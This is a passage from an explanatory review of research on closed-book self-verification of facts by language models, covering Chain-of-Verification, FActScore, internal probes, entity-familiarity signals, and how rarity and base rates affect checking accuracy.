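| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −0.11 |

Davidson and colleagues also subtract production accuracy from verification accuracy, and conclude that the gap is wider in smaller models. But they don't correct this difference for guessing. Without that correction, GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap of the six models, at 39 points, even though its verdicts were less accurate than chance. With the correction, smaller models are worse at verification as well as production.

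Verification can help when a subject has moderate coverage. GPT 5.4 produced the right score for only half of the basketball games from around 2013. Suppose two people disagree about one of those games and one of them is right. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if the model judges both claims, it will accept only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, both 10% of the time, and neither about 18% of the time. They multiplied the model's average rates of accepting right and wrong claims, which assumes that its two verdicts on the same game are independent.

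The lottery test shows what happens when models have had too little exposure to a fact. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false numbers in 40% of cases, compared with about 29% if their errors had been independent, so asking a second model would often not have helped. No model declined to give a verdict, although several often declined to produce the numbers. In one response, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had no access to a lottery database. It then accepted the claim without any information about the draw, guessing that the statement matched the test's source data because statements in such prompts often do.

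Subject and year are only rough measures of exposure, and some false claims were easier to spot than others. A model that remembers only who won a basketball game can reject any altered score that reverses the result, but it has no such shortcut for lottery numbers. Some of the difference between subjects may therefore come from the kind of claim rather than from exposure.

### Where self-checking can help

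If the thresholds hold, self-checking helps most with facts that a model can verify but not reliably produce. It doesn't help with facts below both thresholds, because the model accepts its right and wrong answers at the same rate. It helps little with facts above both, because the model makes few errors on them.

In Davidson and colleagues' tests, however, the false claims came from the researchers, not the model. They defined a score for a model that judges its own answers, in which α is the model's error rate, but did not test it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, provide the missing figures for Gemma 3 27B, which answered 75.5% of a set of trivia questions correctly. When shown its own answers, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. About 82% of its verdicts were right, compared with 75.5% if it had approved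 everything, which gives a corrected score of about 0.06. A second attempt at each question raised its accuracy to 79.2%.

The same model was much better at rejecting supplied wrong answers than its own. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. It accepted 11% of answers that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of answers to unrelated questions. Part of this gap arises because its own wrong answers came only from questions it had got wrong, while the supplied ones also covered questions whose answers it knew.

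*Verification Mirage* (2026) more directly compares how models judge their own errors and those of other models, using questions about medical images. It adjusts for how lenient each model is as a judge and how convincing each model's errors are. For all six models tested, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced the answer itself. Tests that use errors from other sources will therefore tend to overstate how well a model checks its own answers.

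In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Qwen 2 models verify their own answers to 3,610 trivia questions, and the gain from verification was below 1% or negative for every model size. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this was because the models had already seen these facts often enough to produce them. If so, the models should have answered nearly all the questions correctly, but Song and colleagues describe their accuracy only as non-trivial. The models may instead have known some of the facts well and others hardly at all, with few in between. Having to judge their own errors may also have limited the gain. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise found smaller gains from verification on factual recall than on logic and mathematics, where a model can work through the steps of a proposed answer.

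## How self-checking performs on well-known and on rare entities

If a model needs a certain amount of exposure to a fact before it can verify it, self-checking should get worse as entities get rarer. The check might improve drafts less, separate true claims from false ones less well, or accept claims that are less often true. Rarity clearly lowers the share of accepted claims that are true, largely because so many drafts about rare entities are wrong to begin with. Its effect on how well the check separates true claims from false ones is less consistent and depends on the method.

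### Scoring a text fact by fact

A biography usually contains both true and false statements, so marking the whole text right or wrong isn't very informative. The most widely used alternative, *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information. It then checks each one against a chosen source, which was Wikipedia in the paper. A text's score is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports, and the FActScore is the average over all the texts. For example, "Ilse Prothero was a Welsh councillor born in Swansea" contains three atomic facts (her nationality, office and birthplace), so it scores 67% if the source supports two of them.

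The score ignores requests that the model declines and doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less. It also counts a true fact as an error if the source doesn't mention it, which matters more for obscure people. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported facts about rare people, they found that three were true.

Human annotators scored ChatGPT's biographies of 183 people this way in 2023. Scores averaged 58% overall, falling from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known.

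More recent models show the same pattern, though the drop is smaller in the strongest one. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had GPT-5 and two small open models describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. An automatic checker compared each description with the subject's Wikipedia page. The table gives the share of supported facts for GPT-5 and for one of the small models:

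| Subject | GPT-5, well-known | GPT-5, rare | Llama 3 8B, well-known | Llama 3 8B, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 50% | 58% | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 88% | 63% | 72% | 43% |
| Car models | 77% | 63% | 53% | 32% |

The size of the drop depends partly on the evidence the checker has. When the checker could also read Wikipedia search results, GPT-5's gap between well-known and rare rivers shrank from 24 points to 13. The test excluded subjects with very short articles because they had too little text to check against, so it doesn't cover the most obscure rivers.

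The drop doesn't appear in every model, either. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Llama 4 Scout's precision stayed between 51% and 54% in all three popularity groups. But its recall was only 6% to 8%, so it left out nearly all the facts it could have given, even about popular entities.

### What Chain-of-Verification corrected

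The results for Chain-of-Verification are now mainly of historical interest, since Dhuliawala and colleagues tested it on Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023. They are still the best-known evidence that a model can improve its own draft without looking anything up. The table shows the best variant on each task:

| Task | Measure | Draft | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a given profession born in a given city | Share of listed names that are right | 17% | 36% |
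| Members of a Wikipedia category | Share of listed names that are right | 12% | 22% |
| Short questions with several answers | F1, which combines precision and recall | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 55.9 | 71.4 |

On the birthplace lists, checking reduced the average number of wrong names from 2.95 in the drafts to 0.68 in the final lists, a net drop of about 77%. It also reduced the average number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38, a net drop of about 36%. As a result, a larger share of the names in the final lists was correct.

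The biographies improved in much the same way. The average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages by the scores suggests that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported ones fell from 9.3 to 8.8. So the score rose mainly because the model deleted false claims. About half of the 15.5-point gain came from an extra step in which the model compared each new answer with the draft and stated whether they agreed.

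Checking clearly added right answers only on the short-answer questions, where recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46. Dhuliawala and colleagues chose these factual questions so that the model would be more likely to have learned the answers, which may be why it could replace errors instead of just deleting them.

They attribute the gains to the difference between long and short questions. Only about 17% of the people in the draft lists were really born in the city, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the individual verification questions about those people. The two figures measure different things, and the 70% applies only to people the model had listed, who are probably better known than average.

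Only the biography results include a breakdown by rarity. Checking raised the FActScore for both rare and frequent facts. This doesn't necessarily show that a model can check facts it doesn't know, because deleting a doubtful claim can raise the score without supplying the missing fact. For example, a model might guess Swansea in the draft and Cardiff in the check, then delete the birthplace. The published averages don't separate such deletions from corrections.

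PerplexityAI, which could search the web, did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts. Overall, Chain-of-Verification scored higher, at 71.4 against 61.6, but both figures come from an automatic version of FActScore that Min and colleagues had found underrates PerplexityAI. Their human annotators gave PerplexityAI 71.5. Most or all of the overall lead may therefore be measurement error, and PerplexityAI's advantage on very rare facts may be larger than it looked.

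Later work has tried to avoid losing so many right answers. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model on examples of checking, so that it verifies as part of answering. The paper reports fewer wrong answers with little loss of right ones, whereas the methods it uses for comparison cut errors mainly by abstaining more.

### Separating true claims from false ones

Asking a model for a verdict on each claim tests more directly what it can check. Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT the atomic facts from its own biographies, one at a time and without any documents, and asked "True or False?" It rated 90% of them as true, while human annotators found support for only 58%, so it must have accepted roughly three quarters or more of the unsupported facts. When the prompt included Wikipedia passages, it rated 65% as true.

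Manakul and colleagues found that checking a claim against repeated samples, as SelfCheckGPT does, worked nearly as well as retrieval. Min and colleagues found it much weaker than retrieval, and they suggest that the earlier test contained better-known people. One false claim in Min and colleagues' tests was that Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect, is Nigerian. A smaller model accepted the claim, apparently because of his name. It still accepted the claim when the researchers compared it with repeated samples, since the same association had shaped the samples.

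The most detailed comparison of closed-book checks so far is by Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*. They tested 18 methods on nine datasets with three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. Each method received a single claim and had to score how likely it was to be true. Four of the methods matter most here:

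- **Sequence probability** is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence.
- **Perplexity** is based on the same probabilities but averages over the words, so that long sentences aren't penalized for their length.
- **Prompted judgement** shows the model ten worked examples and asks for a short explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE".
- **INTRA**, the researchers' own method, trains small classifiers to read the model's internal activity.

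INTRA starts from the *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each of its layers. For each layer in the middle third of the model, it takes a weighted average of the hidden states across the claim, and a linear classifier turns that average into a probability that the claim is true. The method then puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale and combines them with learned weights:

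INTRA score = Σ βₗ × q(pₗ) + b

Here pₗ is the probability from layer l, q is the rescaling, βₗ is the layer's weight and b is a constant. The middle layers gave the best results. Using only the first nine layers of Llama lowered the average ROC-AUC from 0.78 to 0.65.

Vazhentsev and colleagues used PopQA to study the effect of rarity. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the questions and a larger model rewrite each answer as a claim, then sorted the claims into five groups by the subject's popularity. INTRA performed best in every group. Prompted judgement did comparatively well on the rarest entities, but its advantage shrank as popularity rose. Sequence probability and perplexity both failed on the rarest entities, though sequence probability improved with popularity.

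The methods ranked differently on rare entities than on well-known ones, so rarity doesn't simply make self-checking worse. If rare claims only gave a model less to go on, all the methods should weaken together and keep roughly the same order. A likely reason for the change is that the probability of a sentence depends on how predictable its words are as well as on whether it is true. An obscure name is improbable in any sentence, and among rare entities the differences between names probably affect the probability more than truth does. Asking the model directly whether a claim is true is less affected by this problem.

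A model prompted to judge a claim may also use clues other than knowledge of the fact. Some right answers about rare people are easy to guess, and a model that accepts whatever sounds plausible will accept many of them. The model may also recognise which entities appeared in its training data, which later experiments test directly. It could do either without knowing the fact. The comparison is mainly between methods, so it doesn't show that prompted judgement is more accurate on rare entities than on popular ones.

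INTRA's lead on PopQA needs a further caution, because the researchers trained it and most of the other supervised methods on a separate part of the same dataset. They kept the entities and question templates in the two parts apart, but the claims were still of the same general kind. The table compares ROC-AUCs on PopQA with averages calculated from the published results on the other eight datasets:

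| Model | INTRA, PopQA | Prompted, PopQA | INTRA, other eight | Prompted, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Outside PopQA, INTRA is only slightly better than prompted judgement for Llama and slightly worse for the other two models, though it is much faster, at about 0.06 seconds per claim compared with 0.25. Its strong results on rare PopQA entities don't show that it would do as well on rare entities in a new kind of claim.

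Two of the other datasets allow a rough comparison between obscure and popular subjects. One contains claims about subjects that have no Wikipedia article, and the other contains claims about popular Wikipedia subjects. With Llama, prompted judgement had an ROC-AUC of 0.74 on the obscure subjects and 0.73 on the popular ones. INTRA had 0.74 and 0.66, and sequence probability had 0.70 on both. None of these methods did worse on the obscure subjects, but the datasets differ in other ways. Llama itself generated the claims about obscure subjects, while a Mistral model generated those about popular subjects, and the false claims in one set may have been easier to spot.

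### Why a mixed test can flatter a check

A checker can have a good overall ROC-AUC on a dataset like PopQA and still be poor at telling true claims about rare entities from false ones. Suppose a test has 100 claims about famous people, of which 80 are true, and 100 about obscure people, of which 10 are true. A checker that scores claims only by fame gives 0.9 to every claim about a famous person and 0.2 to every claim about an obscure one. Its overall ROC-AUC is about 0.85, but within each group it is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

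Within each group all the scores are tied, so the ROC-AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Across the whole test it rises to 0.85, because most true claims are about famous people and most false ones are about obscure people. The checker would be useful for deciding which subjects to trust, but it couldn't separate the true claims from the false ones among the ten about obscure people.

This may help explain a result in *DECK* (2026), which compared 15 ways of scoring answers on four datasets. The scores separated right from wrong answers best on PopQA, even though it contains many rare entities. P(True) had an ROC-AUC there of 0.80 for GPT-4o, 0.70 for Llama 3 8B and 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. PopQA covers a wide range of popularity, so a score that tracks how well known an entity is would do well on it. Only results within narrow popularity groups, like those of Vazhentsev and colleagues,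 can rule out this explanation.

Checks also differ in what they are trained to predict. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe that reads hidden states and gives each part of an answer an uncertainty score. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.908 to 0.944 across five models, higher than INTRA's on PopQA. But the labels came from repeated samples, and a claim counted as uncertain if many of the samples failed to support it. The probe therefore predicts whether the model would give the same answer again rather than whether the answer is right.

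### When most of the drafts are wrong

Even if a checker separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on every subject, a larger share of the answers it accepts will be wrong on subjects where more of the drafts are wrong. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 600 of 1,000 drafts are right, it accepts 480 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers are right. If only 50 of 1,000 are right, it accepts 40 right answers and 285 wrong ones, so only about 12% are right.

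In general, if p is the share of drafts that are right, a the share of right answers the checker accepts and b the share of wrong answers it accepts, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table shows the same hypothetical checker applied to four kinds of subject. The 80% and 16% rows use ChatGPT's scores for the best-known and rarest people in Min and colleagues' test, with each atomic fact treated as an answer.

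| Drafts that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 47% |
| 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 16% | 34% | 95% |
| 5% | 12% | 99% |

The checker's ROC-AUC is 0.75 in every row, and it always catches 70% of the wrong answers, so only the mix of right and wrong drafts changes. As subjects get rarer, its approvals become much less reliable and its rejections more so. On rare subjects, the check may therefore be quite useful for deciding which claims to delete, but anyone who treats a passed check as proof will usually be misled.

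This happened with the birthplace lists. On net, Chain-of-Verification kept about 64% of the right names and 23% of the wrong ones, which is about as good as the hypothetical checker. But only 17% of the names in the drafts were right, so almost two thirds of the names in the final lists were still wrong.

Making the checker stricter can help only up to a point. If 5% of drafts are right and the checker accepts 80% of right answers, it must accept only about 1% of wrong answers for 80% of its approvals to be correct. For facts below the lower exposure threshold, the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so if 5% of the drafts are right, only 5% of the accepted answers are too.

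Good calibration doesn't solve this problem, because a well-calibrated checker may still be unable to tell true claims from false ones. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with languages that have little training text. It introduces a score that compares the probability a model assigns to a claim when told it is true with the probability when told it is false. The score improved calibration, but every method tested was poor at separating true from false claims in those languages, which made the calibrated scores less useful.

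### Estimating accuracy from a model's verdicts

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, proposed a formula that links a model's verdicts on its own claims to the accuracy of its text. It uses two scores. *Self-known* is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct, and *self-unknown* is the share of unsupported claims that it judges incorrect. The invented checker above has a self-known score of 0.8 and a self-unknown score of 0.7. If f is the share of all claims that are supported, the formula is:

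f = (1 − self-unknown) / (2 − self-unknown − self-known)

The derivation starts from the share of claims the model accepts. It accepts a fraction "self-known" of the supported claims and a fraction "1 − self-unknown" of the unsupported ones, so the total is:

share accepted = self-known × f + (1 − self-unknown) × (1 − f)

Tu and colleagues then assume that the model isn't overconfident, so the share it accepts equals the share that is supported. Replacing "share accepted" with f and solving gives the formula.

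For the invented checker, the formula gives 0.3/0.5, or 60%. That is correct when 60% of the drafts are right, because the checker then accepts exactly 60% of them. But the formula also gives 60% when only 5% of the drafts are right, because the checker's two scores haven't changed. The checker then accepts about 33% of the drafts, far more than are right, so the assumption no longer holds. Since the accuracy of drafts falls with rarity, a formula that depends only on the two scores can be badly wrong for rare entities.

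Direct evidence also counts against the assumption. In Min and colleagues' test, ChatGPT accepted 90% of the facts in its own biographies, though only 58% were supported. Tu and colleagues used the same biographies but turned each fact into a question with a proposed answer, and added "None of the above" to the options "True" and "False". ChatGPT then stopped accepting many of the supported claims, while its verdicts on unsupported ones hardly changed. With this prompt, the formula closely matched the human scores.

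Tu and colleagues take the change as a sign that the extra option better measures what the model knows. But the option made the verdicts less useful for checking claims, because the model rejected more true claims and caught almost no additional false ones. The formula fitted better because the share of claims the model accepted had fallen closer to the share that was supported, which can happen even if the model gets no better at telling true claims from false ones.

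The formula also implies that a model which rejects more of its own false claims writes less accurate text, and Tu and colleagues observed this association. Under their assumption, a model that rejects more claims must have made more false ones, so the association doesn't show that spotting errors makes a model less accurate. The formula can't replace fact-checking, because calculating the two scores requires knowing which claims are supported, and that is enough to calculate the accuracy directly.

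The two scores are more useful for showing which kind of mistake a check makes. When Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote biographies with Wikipedia passages in its prompt, it made fewer unsupported claims, but it also accepted a much smaller share of its own supported claims than it did without the passages. Tu and colleagues suggest that it judged some facts from the passages to be wrong because it had no prior knowledge of them.

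## Detecting ignorance without knowing the missing fact

A model that hasn't stored Ilse Prothero's birthplace has nothing to check its answer against, so it seems to have no way to detect an error.

Someone who has never heard of Prothero can say at once that they don't know where she was born. They don't have to rule out any towns first, because they don't recognise the name. A model could do something similar if its internal activity differs between names that appeared often in its training data and names that didn't. Such a difference is a *familiarity signal*, a sign that the model recognises an entity, whether or not it knows the fact in question.

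### Why an unfamiliar name is evidence

The argument for using this signal has five steps:

1. To state a specific fact about a person reliably, a model needs enough training text about that person.
2. Such text also repeats the person's name, so the model should come to process that name differently from one it has hardly seen.
3. An unfamiliar name is therefore evidence that the model never learned specific facts about the person.
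4. If it gives a birthplace anyway, the birthplace is a guess.
5. When a question has many possible answers, a guess is usually wrong.

None of these steps uses the right answer. Recognising a person's name requires less knowledge than saying where they were born, and failing to recognise it requires even less.

The last step depends on the question. Let s be the chance that the model has stored the fact and can recall it, and g the chance that a guess is right. Then:

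chance of a right answer = s + (1 − s) × g

For an unfamiliar name, s is close to zero, so the chance of a correct answer is roughly g. That is about 1 in 365 for a birthday, but a model that guesses a Welsh councillor was born in Wales will often be right. An unfamiliar name therefore shows that an answer is a guess, but not that it is false.

For a familiar name, s can be anything from 0 to 1. A model may recognise an actor without knowing which school he attended. An unfamiliar name is therefore stronger evidence that the model lacks a fact than a familiar name is that the model knows it.

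### Early work on predicting "I know"

Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model can learn to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. They trained this prediction, called P(IK), on 30 copies of each question, one for each graded answer. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones gave 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

They first trained a model with 52 billion parameters on trivia questions alone, then tested it on other tasks. A second version also trained on arithmetic, story completion and Python programming, but not on mathematical word problems. The table gives the ROC-AUC for separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't:

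| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, the score carried over well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other three tasks. It was often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, mostly because it was too low. On story completion, it was low for nearly everything.

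P(IK) measures the chance of a right answer, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 can pick at random and be right about three times in four.

P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same design that were trained on different text. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on trivia questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the second got right. The second model's averages were 48% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the first got right. P(IK) therefore reflected what the particular model knew, but only slightly. Most of its success on trivia probably came from something that affected both models, such as how well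 known the subject was.

### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the familiarity signal inside the model. Their tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's hidden state x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, and b is a constant. Each a gives the strength of one direction in the current hidden state. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero strengths, so only a few directions are active at once. That is why researchers can often work out what a direction responds to by looking at the text that activates it.

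The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded everything in between. They then read the hidden state at the last token of each name and scored each direction:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

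They reversed the subtraction to find directions for known names. In each case they chose the direction whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, so that it would work for films as well as players.

One of the resulting directions responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The other, the direction for unknown names, responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". It was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

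To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added a multiple of one direction to the hidden state, a technique called *steering*, while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined nearly all of them when steered towards "unknown", and declined slightly less often than without steering when steered towards "known". Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

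The sparse autoencoders were trained on the model as it was before chat training, which suggests that pretraining produced the signal and chat training then linked it to refusing. The "unknown" direction also weakened the model's *attention* to the name. Attention carries facts about an entity forward to the point where the model answers.

The added vector was about twice as large as the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But steering had a strong effect in both directions in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) steered it along a single familiarity direction. Refusals rose from 24% to 100% on well-known entities and fell from 73% to 0% on unknown ones.

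In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. They found groups of internal features that push the model to say it can't answer. These features are active by default when a user asks a question. Unfamiliar names strengthen them, while familiar names suppress them. The model answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it said it could find no record of him. When the researchers switched on the features for known answers during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

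The account is incomplete. Switching on the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect.

### Reading the signal before the model answers

Ferrando and colleagues labelled whole entities, whereas Aijaz and colleagues tested individual facts from their Arabic Wikipedia collection. For each of three models, they chose 5,000 questions, half in Arabic and half in English. In each language, half the questions were about known facts and half about unknown facts that the model had got wrong in all eight attempts. They ran each question through the model once, recorded the hidden states just before the answer would begin, and trained a linear classifier to separate known from unknown facts.

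At the best layer, the classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. The classifier needs labelled facts for training, but can then flag a new question without being given the answer. Aijaz and colleagues also found that one sampled answer identifies unknown facts with 91% to 97% precision, but only once someone has graded it against the right answer.

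Several controls suggest that the classifier wasn't relying on superficial clues:

- With shuffled labels, the ROC-AUC was about 0.5.
- Question length alone gave at most 0.58, and the subject's popularity alone at most 0.60.
- When the researchers matched known and unknown questions for length, the figure for Gemma-4-31B was 0.831, lower than before but still high.
- At layer 0, before the model has done any processing, the ROC-AUC was also about 0.5.

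The layer-0 result is weaker evidence than it looks because the last token of the prompt is presumably the same formatting marker for every question, so it couldn't carry information about the question at that layer. The controls also don't account for question type. If a model usually gets countries right and dates wrong, a classifier could do well by detecting questions about dates, without detecting whether the model recognises the subject.

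The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of data on weakly known facts. The classifier was given only facts that the model nearly always got right and facts that it always got wrong, which are the easiest to tell apart. In practice, many of the difficult decisions concern facts that a model gets right in perhaps three attempts out of eight, and Aijaz and colleagues didn't record hidden states for those.

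The test used equal numbers of known and unknown facts, although most facts in the full collection are unknown. On the full collection, as with drafts about rare entities, the classifier would still help find unknown facts, but a pass would be much weaker evidence that the model knows the fact.

The method was not tested on the two largest models, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.6-35B, which use only part of their weights for each token. Its ROC-AUC fell as model size increased across the three models that were tested, so it may not work as well on larger ones.

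Brzezinka provides some evidence about the middle of the range, though for entities rather than facts. It used 1,200 real Polish people and places, spread evenly across ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. In all four model families, a classifier could tell real names from invented ones. Among the real names, however, its scores clearly rose with popularity only in the two families trained heavily on Polish text, where each model's average rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57. In the other two families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11.

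Further training on Polish text raised this correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, which supports the idea that exposure produces the gradation. In a model with less exposure, the signal may show that a name is real but barely indicate how much the model has learned about the entity.

### A famous person and an obscure fact

A familiarity signal is most likely to mislead when the model recognises the person but lacks the particular fact. For example, the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known answers, and when the researchers suppressed those features enough,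 the model declined to answer.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how far recognition and accuracy can diverge in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each model was asked to say in one sentence who someone was. A linear classifier trained on internal activity separated well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly in every model, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. Other measures of internal activity also separated well-known names from real but obscure ones, so the signal wasn't just a reaction to made-up words.

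Accuracy was a different matter. The table shows how many of 42 well-known athletes each model described correctly in all five attempts:

| Model size | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly but then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Strict grading also penalised some answers that had only been cut short, so the lenient figures may be fairer. Even so, the smallest model recognised nearly all the athletes but reliably described only six. Telling right answers from wrong ones about these athletes was much harder than detecting invented names, and the results varied widely between models and grading rules.

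A better signal would depend on both the person and the question. Ferrando and colleagues found one candidate, a direction that becomes active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. Its activation just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.73.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, looked more directly for a signal that a model can't recall a fact. For about half of the 3,669 entities in their data, Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one attribute and failed to recall at least one other. They trained a classifier to predict whether the model could recall an attribute from its hidden state at the end of an unfinished sentence, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". The classifier had a ROC-AUC of about 0.90.

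This is the best evidence here that a model can signal that it lacks a fact about a familiar entity, but the test was easier than it sounds. The researchers counted a fact as known if most of the informative tokens in the right answer were among the model's top 500 predictions, and as forgotten if most were in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. They left out the facts in between. A right answer whose tokens ranked 400th would count as known, although the model would almost never give it.

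The results also combine facts about many entities, so some of the classifier's success may still come from recognising the entity. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 65% when the prompt began with other statements about the same entity. The added statements may have made the entity seem more familiar without supplying the missing fact.

### An obscure person with a famous name

If another Welsh councillor, as obscure as Prothero, were named Dylan Thomas, the name would be familiar to a model because of the poet, who was born in Swansea. Asked for the councillor's birthplace, the model might say Swansea without any sign of ignorance, because it would have recalled a real fact about someone else. GPT-4's wrong answer about the author of *Choke* may have been an error of this kind.

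Names made of common parts seem to be less of a problem. The "unknown" direction in Gemma 2 was active on Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player with an ordinary first name and surname, and on Michael Joordan, which differs from a famous name by one letter. Both full names were unfamiliar. When an obscure person has exactly the same name as a famous one, the model can only tell them apart by context.

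Models don't always use that context well. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested names that can refer to more than one thing. The models chose the right meaning 85% of the time on average, and as little as 75% when the prompt gave too few clues. They also favoured some meanings over others. Accuracy could well be lower for someone as obscure as the councillor, since the model may have nothing stored about the less famous of the two people.

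Adding a description to a name should help the model distinguish entities that share it. Tamoyan and colleagues included the type of entity in every prompt for this reason, citing the basketball player Michael Jordan and the computer scientist of the same name. A description can steer the model away from a famous namesake, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will then treat the name as unfamiliar.

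### A wrong answer that is itself famous

Familiarity can also come from the answer. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity roughly, by how many Wikipedia language editions cover it. Depending on the subject, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones.

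The pattern was much stronger for birthplaces than for films:

| Question | Typical popularity of the right answer | Typical popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer | Share of wrong answers that were distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film director | 21 | 5 | 79% |
| Song performer | 31.5 | 39 | 82% |
| Player's birthplace | 75 | 186 | 13% |

The first two columns of figures are medians for the questions that ChatGPT got wrong. For birthplaces, it defaulted to a few famous cities. For films, its typical wrong answer was a director much less well known than the right one, so the paper's title doesn't describe the typical error there. Other wrong answers were closely associated with the subject, such as a film's producer in place of its director.

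Across all models and subjects, the models gave the words of their wrong answers an average probability of 0.765. For films and songs, models tended to be more confident in wrong answers that Wikipedia articles often mentioned together with the subject. For birthplaces, that link was absent or very weak, but confidence in wrong answers rose slightly with the player's popularity. These are correlations, and Ni and colleagues couldn't see the models' training data, so the results don't show that familiarity from training caused the overconfidence.

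A small network was then trained to correct the confidence scores using popularity and how often the subject and answer appear together. This lowered the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254. Most of the drop didn't depend on popularity, since a standard correction that used only the original confidence lowered it to 0.305. The co-occurrence data did help the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, raising the ROC-AUC from 0.840 to 0.877.

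But those counts came from Wikipedia, so the correction wasn't a closed-book check. With the counts, the corrected scores correctly classified 83.7% of answers as right or wrong, compared with 77.1% for the original confidence. When the models estimated popularity themselves, accuracy fell to 79.0%.

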